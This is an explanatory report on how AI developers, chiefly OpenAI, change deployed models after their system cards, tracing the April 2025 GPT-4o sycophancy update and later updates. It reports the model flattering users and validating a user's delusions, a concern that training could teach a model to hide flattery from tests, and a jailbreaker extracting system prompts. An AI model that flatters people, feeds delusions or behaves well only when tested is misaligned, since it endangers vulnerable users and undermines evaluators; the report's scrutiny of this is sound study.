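# Changes to AI models after release, and the safety evaluations they bypass

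## What does a system card describe, and what can change after it is published?

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a document with each major release, describing the safety tests they ran and how the model scored. OpenAI and Anthropic call it a system card, and Google calls it a model card. Regulators, business customers and researchers use these cards as evidence of how a model behaves. After a card is published, the companies continue to retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions and change which model answers which question. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can go through several such changes between one card and the next. Whether a card still describes the product depends on what the developer tested and what it has changed since.

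### One version in one configuration

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a typical recent example, reports how often the model gave safe answers to difficult requests modelled on real conversations, how it treated users under 18, how well it resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), and whether instructions hidden in outside material could take control of it. The card also gives OpenAI's assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for risks of severe harm. Astra is the first OpenAI model that the company rates Critical in cybersecurity.

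Each score in a system card covers something narrower than the product. OpenAI ran the main content tests on the model "without system-level safeguards", meaning without the filters that screen conversations in the live service. Scores also depend on how much the model reasons before it answers. For an August 2026 update to an earlier model family, documented in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most use happens there, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper bound of the model's capabilities.

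A system card's scores also apply only to the version tested. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that the scores it published at launch for earlier models reflect the versions it evaluated then, while the comparison columns beside Astra may come from later versions. Two cards can therefore give different scores for the same model name and both be correct. Within three weeks of launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, after finding a misconfiguration. Such a correction fixes the record of the launch version but does not cover newer ones. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reports that OpenAI gave this limit as its reason for opening a separate web page of safety results that it would update over time, saying that system cards "share safety metrics at launch".

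### The path of a single message

ChatGPT uses a router, software that decides which model will answer a message. Before October 2025, the router sent conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. On October 3, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company began rolling out a version of its quicker model, GPT-5 Instant, that it had trained to handle distress better. The router then began sending many of those conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead. Someone who told ChatGPT in September that they could no longer cope, and sent the same message in late October, could have received replies from two different models.

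The software then puts the system prompt in front of the message. These standing instructions set tone and rules, and the operator can edit them without retraining the model. OpenAI edited them on January 22, 2026 to make another model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational. The software can also add stored details about the user at this point, which OpenAI calls memory. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of the truth or their interests.

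Developers can also change the weights, the learned numbers that turn all this text into a reply, through post-training. OpenAI says it first fine-tunes the model on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. OpenAI released five major updates of this sort to GPT-4o in the year after launching it in May 2024. The operator also decides how long a reasoning model may think, and a shorter limit can produce a different answer from the same weights.

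The model may call tools before it replies. If it searches the web for a local crisis line, the reply depends on the search results, so a change to the search index can also change the reply.

Last, a safety classifier, a separate program that screens for forbidden content, may stop the reply before the user sees it. In August 2026 OpenAI added a barrier outside the model against graphic erotic content. GPT-5.6 Sol, the new ChatGPT model, had scored worse in this area than the model it replaced. OpenAI leaves such barriers out of its main content tests, so it could tighten or loosen them, and change what people see, without changing any of those test scores.

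### Three layers of change

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, a study of what AI providers disclose after release, sort these changes into three layers.

The model layer covers any change to the weights or to the form in which the provider runs them, such as the October 2025 retraining of GPT-5 Instant. It also covers quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computation. Together AI and Groq both host gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to run. Together AI states that it serves the model in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses.

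In the system layer sit the prompts, classifiers, routing rules, tools, retrieval systems and limits on thinking time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, supplies two examples. On March 4, 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long spells of thinking made the interface look frozen. On April 16 it added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter. In combination with other prompt changes, Anthropic found, this hurt the quality of the code, and the company withdrew the instruction four days later. The weights never changed, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported. (Edits to standing instructions also figured in the trouble that Elon Musk's company xAI had with its chatbot Grok in 2025.)

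Surface-layer changes give users different behavior under the same model name, depending on the product they use or the point in the conversation. Since August 6, 2026, OpenAI has used the name GPT-5.6 Sol for two models, a new version in ordinary ChatGPT chats and the July version in Codex, its coding product, and in ChatGPT's Work mode (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The other kind of surface change is substituting a different model mid-conversation. From March 2026, ChatGPT subscribers who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking got the smaller GPT-5.4 mini instead.

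These layers are hard for users to tell apart because they see only the reply. Users complained about the Claude Code faults for six weeks and described very different symptoms, because each change reached a different group of users on its own schedule. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the faults at first. Even with full access to its own system, the company needed weeks to find the causes, all of which lay outside the weights.

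### Snapshots and aliases

Software developers reach these models through an API, a programming interface in which each request names a model. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version, and often include a date. Others are aliases, which stay the same while the provider replaces the snapshot behind them. OpenAI's *chat-latest* documentation page recommends using snapshots to "lock in a specific version" so that behavior stays consistent, but chat-latest is an alias, and the page lists only chat-latest itself as a snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers records a new model behind that name on May 5, May 28, June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026.

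OpenAI is open about this and advises customers to build products on other models. It can also be easy for customers to keep using the old version when an alias changes. When OpenAI moved the name gpt-realtime-mini to a newer snapshot in January 2026, it told customers which dated identifier would still give them the old one.

A system card is hard to match to a released model when it names the model family but not the snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. Its system card reports scores for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while OpenAI's API offers a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, and nothing in the card connects that snapshot to either name. Abraham and Bucknall found the same problem at most of the nine providers whose disclosures they scored.

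A system can also change while its name stays the same. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in the way they encoded images, without renaming either model. The company recommended that customers who send images run their own evaluations again. This was good advice, and it implied that results from before the fix might no longer hold.

### Announcement and evaluation

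Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience "without corresponding public disclosure". When scoring, they count a disclosure only if it links the change to a specific named version and an effective date. A new routing rule can be a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same.

In places the two authors also count re-evaluation among the things that stop an update from being silent. But a company can announce a change without testing its safety again, or test the change thoroughly without telling anyone. OpenAI's record includes a possible example of each.

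| | OpenAI tested it for safety | No safety test on record |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced at the time** | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT, August 6, 2026 | New default personality in GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt, January 22, 2026 |
| **Not actively announced** | GPT-4o update, April 25, 2025 | Accidental cut to GPT-5.2's "Extended" thinking time, January 10, 2026 |

Only the first fits cleanly. OpenAI published test results for the August models on the day it released them, and its *Deployment safety* page now lists similar supplements for updates made in October 2026. The release note for the January personality change contains no safety results, but OpenAI may have run tests without publishing them. The GPT-4o update went through safety evaluations before release, but none of them measured sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.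 OpenAI later acknowledged that it "didn't proactively announce it", though release notes of some kind existed. In the table, "tested" means only that tests took place.

In the thinking-time case, OpenAI meant to shorten the Standard and Light settings and lowered Extended by mistake. It restored the setting and explained the error on February 4, twenty-five days later. Since nobody intended the change, presumably nobody tested it beforehand. The safety stakes were probably small, but a rule requiring companies to disclose the changes they decide on would miss accidental changes like this one.

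Announcing a change to a model tells outsiders when it happened, so a hospital or school that has built something on the model knows when to check it again. Evaluating the change can catch a fault before it reaches users, but if the company doesn't announce the change, users who notice a difference can't tell whether the model changed or their own use of it did.

### Why developers keep updating

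The best argument for frequent updates is that they fix faults, including safety faults, faster than major releases could. When OpenAI's staff concluded on Sunday, April 27, 2025 that GPT-4o was misbehaving, they changed the system prompt that night. The full rollback to the previous version started on Monday and took about 24 hours. That June the company withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

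Updates can also improve on the model described in the launch card. OpenAI tested several versions of GPT-5.5 Instant on the same set of deliberately difficult prompts, where a score of 1 means no forbidden output. The original May 2026 release scored 0.829 on sexual content involving minors and 0.604 on gore. After the May 28 update, the scores were 0.991 and 0.797. A rule against changing the model after its card was published would have kept the lower-scoring version in service.

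Some scores worsened with the June update. The score on sexual content involving minors fell back to 0.939, still well above its launch level, and the hate speech score fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.965. The hate speech drop may be due to chance, since OpenAI treats a similar gap on extremism between the June version and GPT-5.6 Sol as statistically insignificant.

The argument from speed is also stronger for some updates than for others. It is strongest for a rollback, which restores a version that has already been tested. A system prompt rewritten late on a Sunday night to fix a fault is a new configuration that nobody has had time to test at length, though leaving the fault in place may be worse. If a change is meant to make a chatbot's tone more conversational, users would lose very little by waiting a week for safety tests.

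## How did the April 2025 update to GPT-4o pass OpenAI's checks?

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, finishing the rollout the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon began posting replies in which ChatGPT gave them undeserved praise. Simon Willison (2025), a developer who blogs about language models, reprinted one that called selling excrement on a stick a genius business idea. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, lists more serious cases. In one, a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls got the reply "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

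Some of these users were plainly teasing the model, but OpenAI later wrote that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI patched the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began the rollback the next day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Altman announced on Tuesday that free users already had the earlier version and that paying users would get it later that day.

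In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, OpenAI attributed the fault to too much weight on "short-term feedback" and gave little detail. On May 2 it published a much longer account of how it trains, checks and releases updates. Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from that account.

### How OpenAI builds and checks an update

OpenAI calls the periodic retraining of a ChatGPT model a mainline update. Engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, combine them into one candidate model, and evaluate it for launch. For the April update, they made many candidates. The company kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

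During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, each with its own weight. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The choice of signals and weights shapes the model's final behavior.

OpenAI then tests the candidate with offline evaluations, which use stored test questions to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Expert testers who know the Model Spec well also spend hours talking to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can block a release. Last, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small group of live users gets the candidate while everyone else keeps the current model. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

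OpenAI reserves two further steps for models at the frontier or products that bring new risks: tests for severe risks, such as help with bioweapons, and adversarial testing by internal and outside experts. It also writes system cards only for what it calls "big new launches", so none of the five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 needed one. OpenAI's release notes for GPT-4o in that period contain no safety results either. By April 2025, the GPT-4o system card therefore described a model several rounds of training older than the one in ChatGPT.

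### What the thumbs-up signal did

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It described only one change in detail, an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company concluded that the combined changes weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

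Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and the model can either point out the weaknesses or praise the plan. The main signal scores the criticism higher, while user feedback scores the praise higher.

| Answer (all numbers invented) | Main signal | User feedback | Combined score, weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

On the main signal alone, the candid answer scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, so training favors the candid answer. Once user feedback carries 40 percent of the weight and the main signal 60 percent, the candid answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. Training then favors the flattering answer, even though the main signal's scores have not changed.

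In this example, the candid answer scores higher as long as the feedback weight is below one third. At a weight of 0.2, it scores 0.74 against 0.66. Suppose engineers are considering two changes, each of which moves 0.2 of the weight from the main signal to signals that score answers the way user feedback does. Either change passes a test on its own because the candid answer still scores higher. Together they raise the weight to 0.4, which produces the table above. This is one way in which separately tested improvements could add up to a fault that none of the tests showed.

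Reinforcement learning can magnify a reward lead as small as 0.04. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates the effect in an idealized version of the training. In its formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* raised to the power β*r*, where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the model in the example started out giving the two answers equally often, the flattering one would make up about 60 percent of its replies at β = 10 and about 88 percent at β = 50. Sycophancy therefore grows when agreeing answers tend to earn more reward than correcting ones. It barely grows on questions where the model was already almost certain to give the same answer whatever the user believed, because training then has no second answer to promote.

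The three researchers also measured how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where reward favored agreement and fell on the others. The study did not use OpenAI's reward signals, and agreeing with a false belief about trivia is very different from praising a bad business plan. Still, the study makes OpenAI's explanation believable, because it found that a modest tilt toward agreement is common and that training pushes behavior in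 the direction of the tilt.

Thumbs ratings may favor sycophancy more than most feedback does, because users are rating answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on the judgments of independent raters, though they did not test this. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made much the same point. Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down when something annoys them, and Lambert suspects that thumbs-up goes disproportionately to answers meant to please.

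OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and it has published neither the weights nor a test of the model trained without the new signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the diagnosis some support, reporting that the OpenAI teams that examined the update found they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. It is less clear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it routinely uses them to teach its models, but three days later it described a signal that this update had "introduced". Willison was surprised that a company with years of such ratings seemed to be using them this way for the first time. OpenAI may have used them before in some other form, but it has not explained the difference between its two accounts.

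### Why each check passed it

OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations, including those that tested behavior, "generally looked good". None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy, although its own Model Spec told the model not to be sycophantic. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse on technical grounds. Anthropic had built one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Georgetown Law points to two sets of test questions that anyone can download.

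The safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime. Sycophancy harms users who have no bad intentions, so those tests would not find it. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, which is closer to the case of the user who had stopped taking medication, but it has not explained how the update did on those tests. The company had tests for other kinds of misbehavior, such as making things up or deceiving users, but used them mainly to track progress and seldom to stop a release.

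Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI says that they were more worried about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees described a clearer warning to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They said the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that the candidate, known internally as HH, was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees recalled that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both versions can be true if the channel was outside the formal testing. If the employees remember correctly, OpenAI's testers had identified the problem as sycophancy before the launch, and the company's public account understates how clear the warning was.

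In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of the updated model, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the Times. But the test was not much of an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help decide whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of the truth would do well in both training and the test. Also, someone who enjoys one flattering reply in an A/B test may grow tired of being praised for every question all weekend or, worse, begin to believe the praise. OpenAI acknowledged something similar in its first explanation, writing that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

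Sources differ on how much OpenAI was trying to increase usage. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that companies that choose updates by A/B test will end up selecting models that retain users, whether or not anyone intends it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. Lambert rejects the theory, popular at the time, that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and backed down only because people complained. People who train model behavior at several companies had told Lambert that retention "isn't remotely on their radar". These reports are compatible, because the trainers may never think about retention while the managers who choose among their candidate models look at how many users return.

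OpenAI launched the update with good scores and happy test users, even though its expert testers were uneasy. It has since called this "the wrong call". Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts' vibe checks. Lambert is more forgiving, because a release decision rests on something like hundreds of measurements, engineers learn to trust measurements over hunches, and odd-feeling models are common enough that a hunch can be wrong. The expert testers were right this time, but we don't know how often they had objected to earlier candidates that turned out fine. A company that delayed a release for every doubt would release very little. But OpenAI would need only some days to find out why its experts were uneasy before it sent an update to 500 million weekly users.

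### The patch, the leaked prompts and the version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI's first fix, on Sunday night, changed the system prompt but not the model's weights. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at the company, then posted that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and that OpenAI had found a fix. OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the text from ChatGPT before and after the change, and Willison compared the two versions.

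The fault lay in the retrained weights, and OpenAI's new prompt was a stopgap until the rollback. The old prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking," which the new one replaced with "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." Outsiders compared the two prompts, and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that the old line was a possible source of the problem. The article, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, also cautioned that the problem probably went deeper than a few words. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line had not caused the fault, and other observers recalled that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

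The leak had given outsiders an exact record of one layer of the deployed system, but they still drew the wrong conclusion because the change that mattered was in a layer they could not see. The new weights also had no public name, which added to the confusion, and Lambert had to make one up, "GPT-4o-new", to write about them.

OpenAI told users that the rollback had returned them to an earlier version "with more balanced behavior", but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that version, the late March update known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman had implied on April 27 that the problem predated the latest update, writing that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, in a post quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Since March, he had been receiving emails from people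 who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI went back no further than GG because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GG, the version OpenAI restored, had been released without a test for sycophancy, which weakened the usual argument that a rollback restores a tested version. The rollback quickly removed the worst of the behavior but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Those cases don't show that any one update was responsible, and some people in that condition would have become ill whatever chatbot they used. But the harms the reporters describe continued through the spring and summer, long after OpenAI had withdrawn HH, the April update.

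### What OpenAI told users about its updates

On the day of the April update, OpenAI's release notes described it in three sentences. The company wrote that it was "optimizing when it saves memories", improving problem-solving in science and mathematics, and making "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. It hoped users would agree that GPT-4o felt more intuitive.

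The release note was accurate but incomplete. Memory and personality had both changed, and the model's more active steering of conversations may well be what HH's testers noticed when they found it too eager to keep talking. But the note left out the new reward signal and the fresher data, listed no known limitations, and named no version. The Decoder complained on April 26 that there was, as usual, no official changelog. By Abraham and Bucknall's standard, this was a silent update despite the release note.

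On August 12, 2024, OpenAI introduced an earlier GPT-4o update, borrowing the app-store phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements", and said that experiments and feedback showed users tended to prefer the new version. It acknowledged that it would like to tell people exactly how the answers differed but could not, because measuring and describing such changes in detail was still "an ongoing area of research".

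Changes made in post-training are hard to describe because they alter a great many answers slightly, leaving no list of edits to publish as there could be for a system prompt. But a company that cannot say how a model's behavior has changed will also struggle to show that the change is safe. In August 2024, OpenAI could report only that users preferred the new version. Eight months later, it gave the same kind of evidence more weight than the doubts of its expert testers.

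The notes between those two dates vary in detail. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote a single line about uploaded files and memory. In November it announced writing that was "more natural, audience-aware", and in January 2025 a later cutoff date for the training data and more emoji. The most detailed note is from March 27, for the update that became the rollback target. In it, OpenAI described better coding and instruction-following and some "fuzzy" improvements in understanding what people mean, and told developers that the model was now the newest snapshot behind the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. It did not mention flattery. Counting August and April, there are six such notes, but OpenAI refers to five major updates and has not said which ones.

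OpenAI never published a separate note about the Sunday night change to the system prompt. Users learned of it from McLaughlin's post and OpenAI's May 2 account. On May 12, however, OpenAI published a note about a smaller edit to GPT-4o's instructions that helped the model call its image generator when a user asked for a picture.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's first explanation, on April 29, contained mostly broad intentions. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback, and refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It would build more guardrails for honesty and transparency, let more users test models before release, and expand its evaluations to find problems other than sycophancy. It promised users more control, including real-time feedback and a choice of default personalities, and said it was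 exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the model's default behavior.

The promises of May 2 are more specific, and some of them can be checked.

| OpenAI's promise of May 2, 2025 | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good | Only if OpenAI reports a launch that it blocked |
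| Add sycophancy evaluations to the release process | Yes, if OpenAI publishes the scores |
| In some cases, offer users an opt-in "alpha" test before launch | Yes, by the users who take part |
| Give expert spot checks more weight in the final decision | No |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | No, without details of the tests |
| Measure better how well models follow the Model Spec | Partly, since outsiders can write tests of their own |
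| Announce updates proactively, "subtle" or not, and explain their known limitations | Yes, from the release notes, except for changes that OpenAI leaves out |

Only the last of these promises is about telling people that a model has changed. The others concern what OpenAI does before a release, and the public mostly has to trust that OpenAI keeps them. OpenAI did not promise to publish safety results with each update, extend system cards beyond big launches, or give every version a public identifier, which Lambert had wanted. It could keep every promise on the list and still leave customers without a safety score for the model they are using.

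Willison, who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a server outage, and Lambert thought people would cite it for years as a description of how companies decide on releases. OpenAI had at least started testing for sycophancy. The harshest response, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calls for expert testers to have an outright veto and for a test of every rule in the Model Spec that a model might break. It also notes that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward, and quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. By the end of July, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent check of them.

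Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad that the company had plainly admitted to having no sycophancy evaluation. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he raised the harder question of what such a test would have shown, and whether passing it would mean that the problem was gone. He had told Goldman that a company that trains a model not to be sycophantic might teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". The model would then score better on a newly added sycophancy test, but the flattery that remained would be the kind that testers and users are least likely to notice.

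## Did OpenAI evaluate its later updates before release?

OpenAI tested at least some of its later updates before release. It announced most of the later updates on the day of release but rarely published safety scores that day. It published scores for some updates weeks later, often in an addendum to an existing system card, and has published none for about half.

The table lists changes to ChatGPT's text models and the routing between them from June 2025 to the end of October 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and model release notes, and on system cards. It leaves out voice, dictation and search, and most models released under a new version number. It includes GPT-5.3 Instant because OpenAI announced it as an update.

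| Date | Update | Part that changed | Announced | Safety scores published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before June 6, 2025 | o4-mini, to improve the length of answers | New snapshot | Only on withdrawal, June 6 | None |
| August 15, 2025 | GPT-5 made "warmer" | Default personality, method not stated | Same day | 73 days later |
| September 17, 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking thinks for less time by default | Thinking time | Same day | None |
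| October 3, 2025 | GPT-5 Instant handles distress better | Weights and routing | Same day | 24 days later |
| December 11, 2025 | Free users no longer switched to a reasoning model automatically | Routing | Same day | Card for the new GPT-5.2 models, same day |
| January 10 and February 3, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking thinks for less time | Thinking time | February 4 | None |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational | System prompt | Same day | None |
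| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant more "measured and grounded" | Model | Same day | None |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant replaces GPT-5.2 Instant | New model | Same day | Own system card |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teaser phrases | Not stated | Same day | None |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant easier to read | Model | Same day | 70 days later |
| June 24, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant better at advice and planning | Model | Same day | 43 days later |
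| August 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol revised for everyday chat | Model and thinking time | Same day | Same day |
| September 14, 2026 | Plus and Pro users no longer switched to a reasoning model automatically | Routing | Same day | None |
| October 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive in ordinary chats | Model | Same day | Supplement, October 2026 |
| October 16, 2026 | GPT-6 Pro faster, with several agents working in parallel | Not stated | Same day | None |
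| October 29, 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | Not stated | No entry in the ChatGPT release notes | Addendum |

"None" in the last column means that OpenAI published no scores labelled with that version's name. OpenAI may have run tests without publishing the results. Some results may also appear in later cards without a version label, because OpenAI compares each new model with the latest version of the old ones. The GPT-5.3 Instant column in the August 2026 card probably describes the model after its March 16 update, but the column is undated.

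Neither OpenAI's model release notes nor its ChatGPT release notes list every update. The ChatGPT notes omit the o4-mini rollback, and the model notes omit the updates of August 15, 2025 and June 24, 2026. For the GPT-6 Luna update of October 29, in the last row, OpenAI lists a safety addendum, but its ChatGPT notes for that day cover only subscription allowances, so it seems to have documented the tests more prominently than the change.

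### The o4-mini rollback

On June 6, 2025, OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini snapshot that it had released less than a week earlier. The snapshot was meant only to improve the length of the model's answers. OpenAI gave its reason for the rollback in one sentence. Its automated monitoring had picked up content flags, which OpenAI does not define but which are presumably messages that its classifiers mark as possible policy violations.

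Monitoring worked as intended with o4-mini, whereas six weeks earlier the clearest warning about GPT-4o had come from users posting screenshots. The o4-mini case also shows that a change to something as harmless as answer length can affect what a model will write. Any tests OpenAI ran before release did not catch this effect.

Monitoring after release can find faults that are too rare to detect in testing beforehand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong and an update raises that rate by 30 percent. In an A/B test with 100,000 conversations in each group, the company would expect about 10 bad conversations with the old model and 13 with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over 100 million conversations after a full release, it would expect 13,000 instead of 10,000, a difference too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI describes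 the same difficulty in its own A/B tests, where undesired answers are so rare that the estimates have "wide error bars". By the time the company has the larger numbers, however, the 3,000 extra conversations have already gone wrong.

Monitoring also catches only the problems someone has built a detector for. Excessive praise for a bad business plan contains nothing forbidden, so a rise in flattery would probably not have raised the flags that caught o4-mini. OpenAI also did not announce the o4-mini snapshot when it released it, so people who used it that week learned of the change only after it was gone. OpenAI did not name the version or say how much the flags had risen.

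### The warmer GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and users complained that it was too reserved and professional. On August 15 the company made its default personality "warmer and more familiar", with small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start". It distinguished these from sycophancy, which it defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". It reported that sycophancy had not increased over the previous personality on the same internal tests described in the GPT-5 system card.

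This was a clear improvement on April. OpenAI had tested for the fault that embarrassed it and told users the result on the day of release. But it published no scores, and it defined the problem too narrowly. A model can harm someone who believes that radio signals are coming through the walls by going along with the belief, even if its reply contains no flattery.

Ten weeks later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the August 15 model's results on two tests that did not exist when the model was released. One covers conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A language model grades the answers, and the score is the share that do not break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) scored the same two versions again on November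 12.

| Test | August 15 model, October scoring | October 3 model, October scoring | August 15 model, November scoring | October 3 model, November scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 0.251 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 0.688 | 0.986 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.922 | 0.978 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.46 | 0.44 | – | – |
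| SimpleQA, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.52 | – | – |

In the October scoring, the August 15 model broke policy in nearly three out of four answers on the mental health test. The model had been ChatGPT's default for seven weeks.

The scores don't show whether the warmer personality caused this, because OpenAI published no result on these tests for the model it launched on August 7, which may have done just as badly. Measuring the effect of the change in tone would require running the same test on the versions before and after it.

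The scores are also a poor guide to how often ChatGPT failed people in ordinary use. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling poorly, and it describes the conversations as typically very long, with undesired replies from past models included in the earlier turns. Such a test will be hard on the models whose failures supplied the material. Suppose that models A and B each mishandle 100 conversations out of 10,000, and that 30 of those are the same. On a test made from A's 100 failures, A scores zero and B scores 70 percent, though the two are equally safe. This effect may explain some of the jump from August to October. Most of the jump is probably real, since OpenAI trained the October model specifically on distress, and the gap on mental health was just as wide when the company scored both versions again.

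Other results changed more. The August model's score on emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.688 in sixteen days, although the model was the same; OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve. The October model's gain on self-harm intent disappeared. Its small decline on extremism became a gain, so that decline was probably noise. The decline on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, is less likely to be noise, because chance doesn't usually raise the hallucination rate by three points on a test that size. That decline is small compared with the gain on mental health, and OpenAI reported it.

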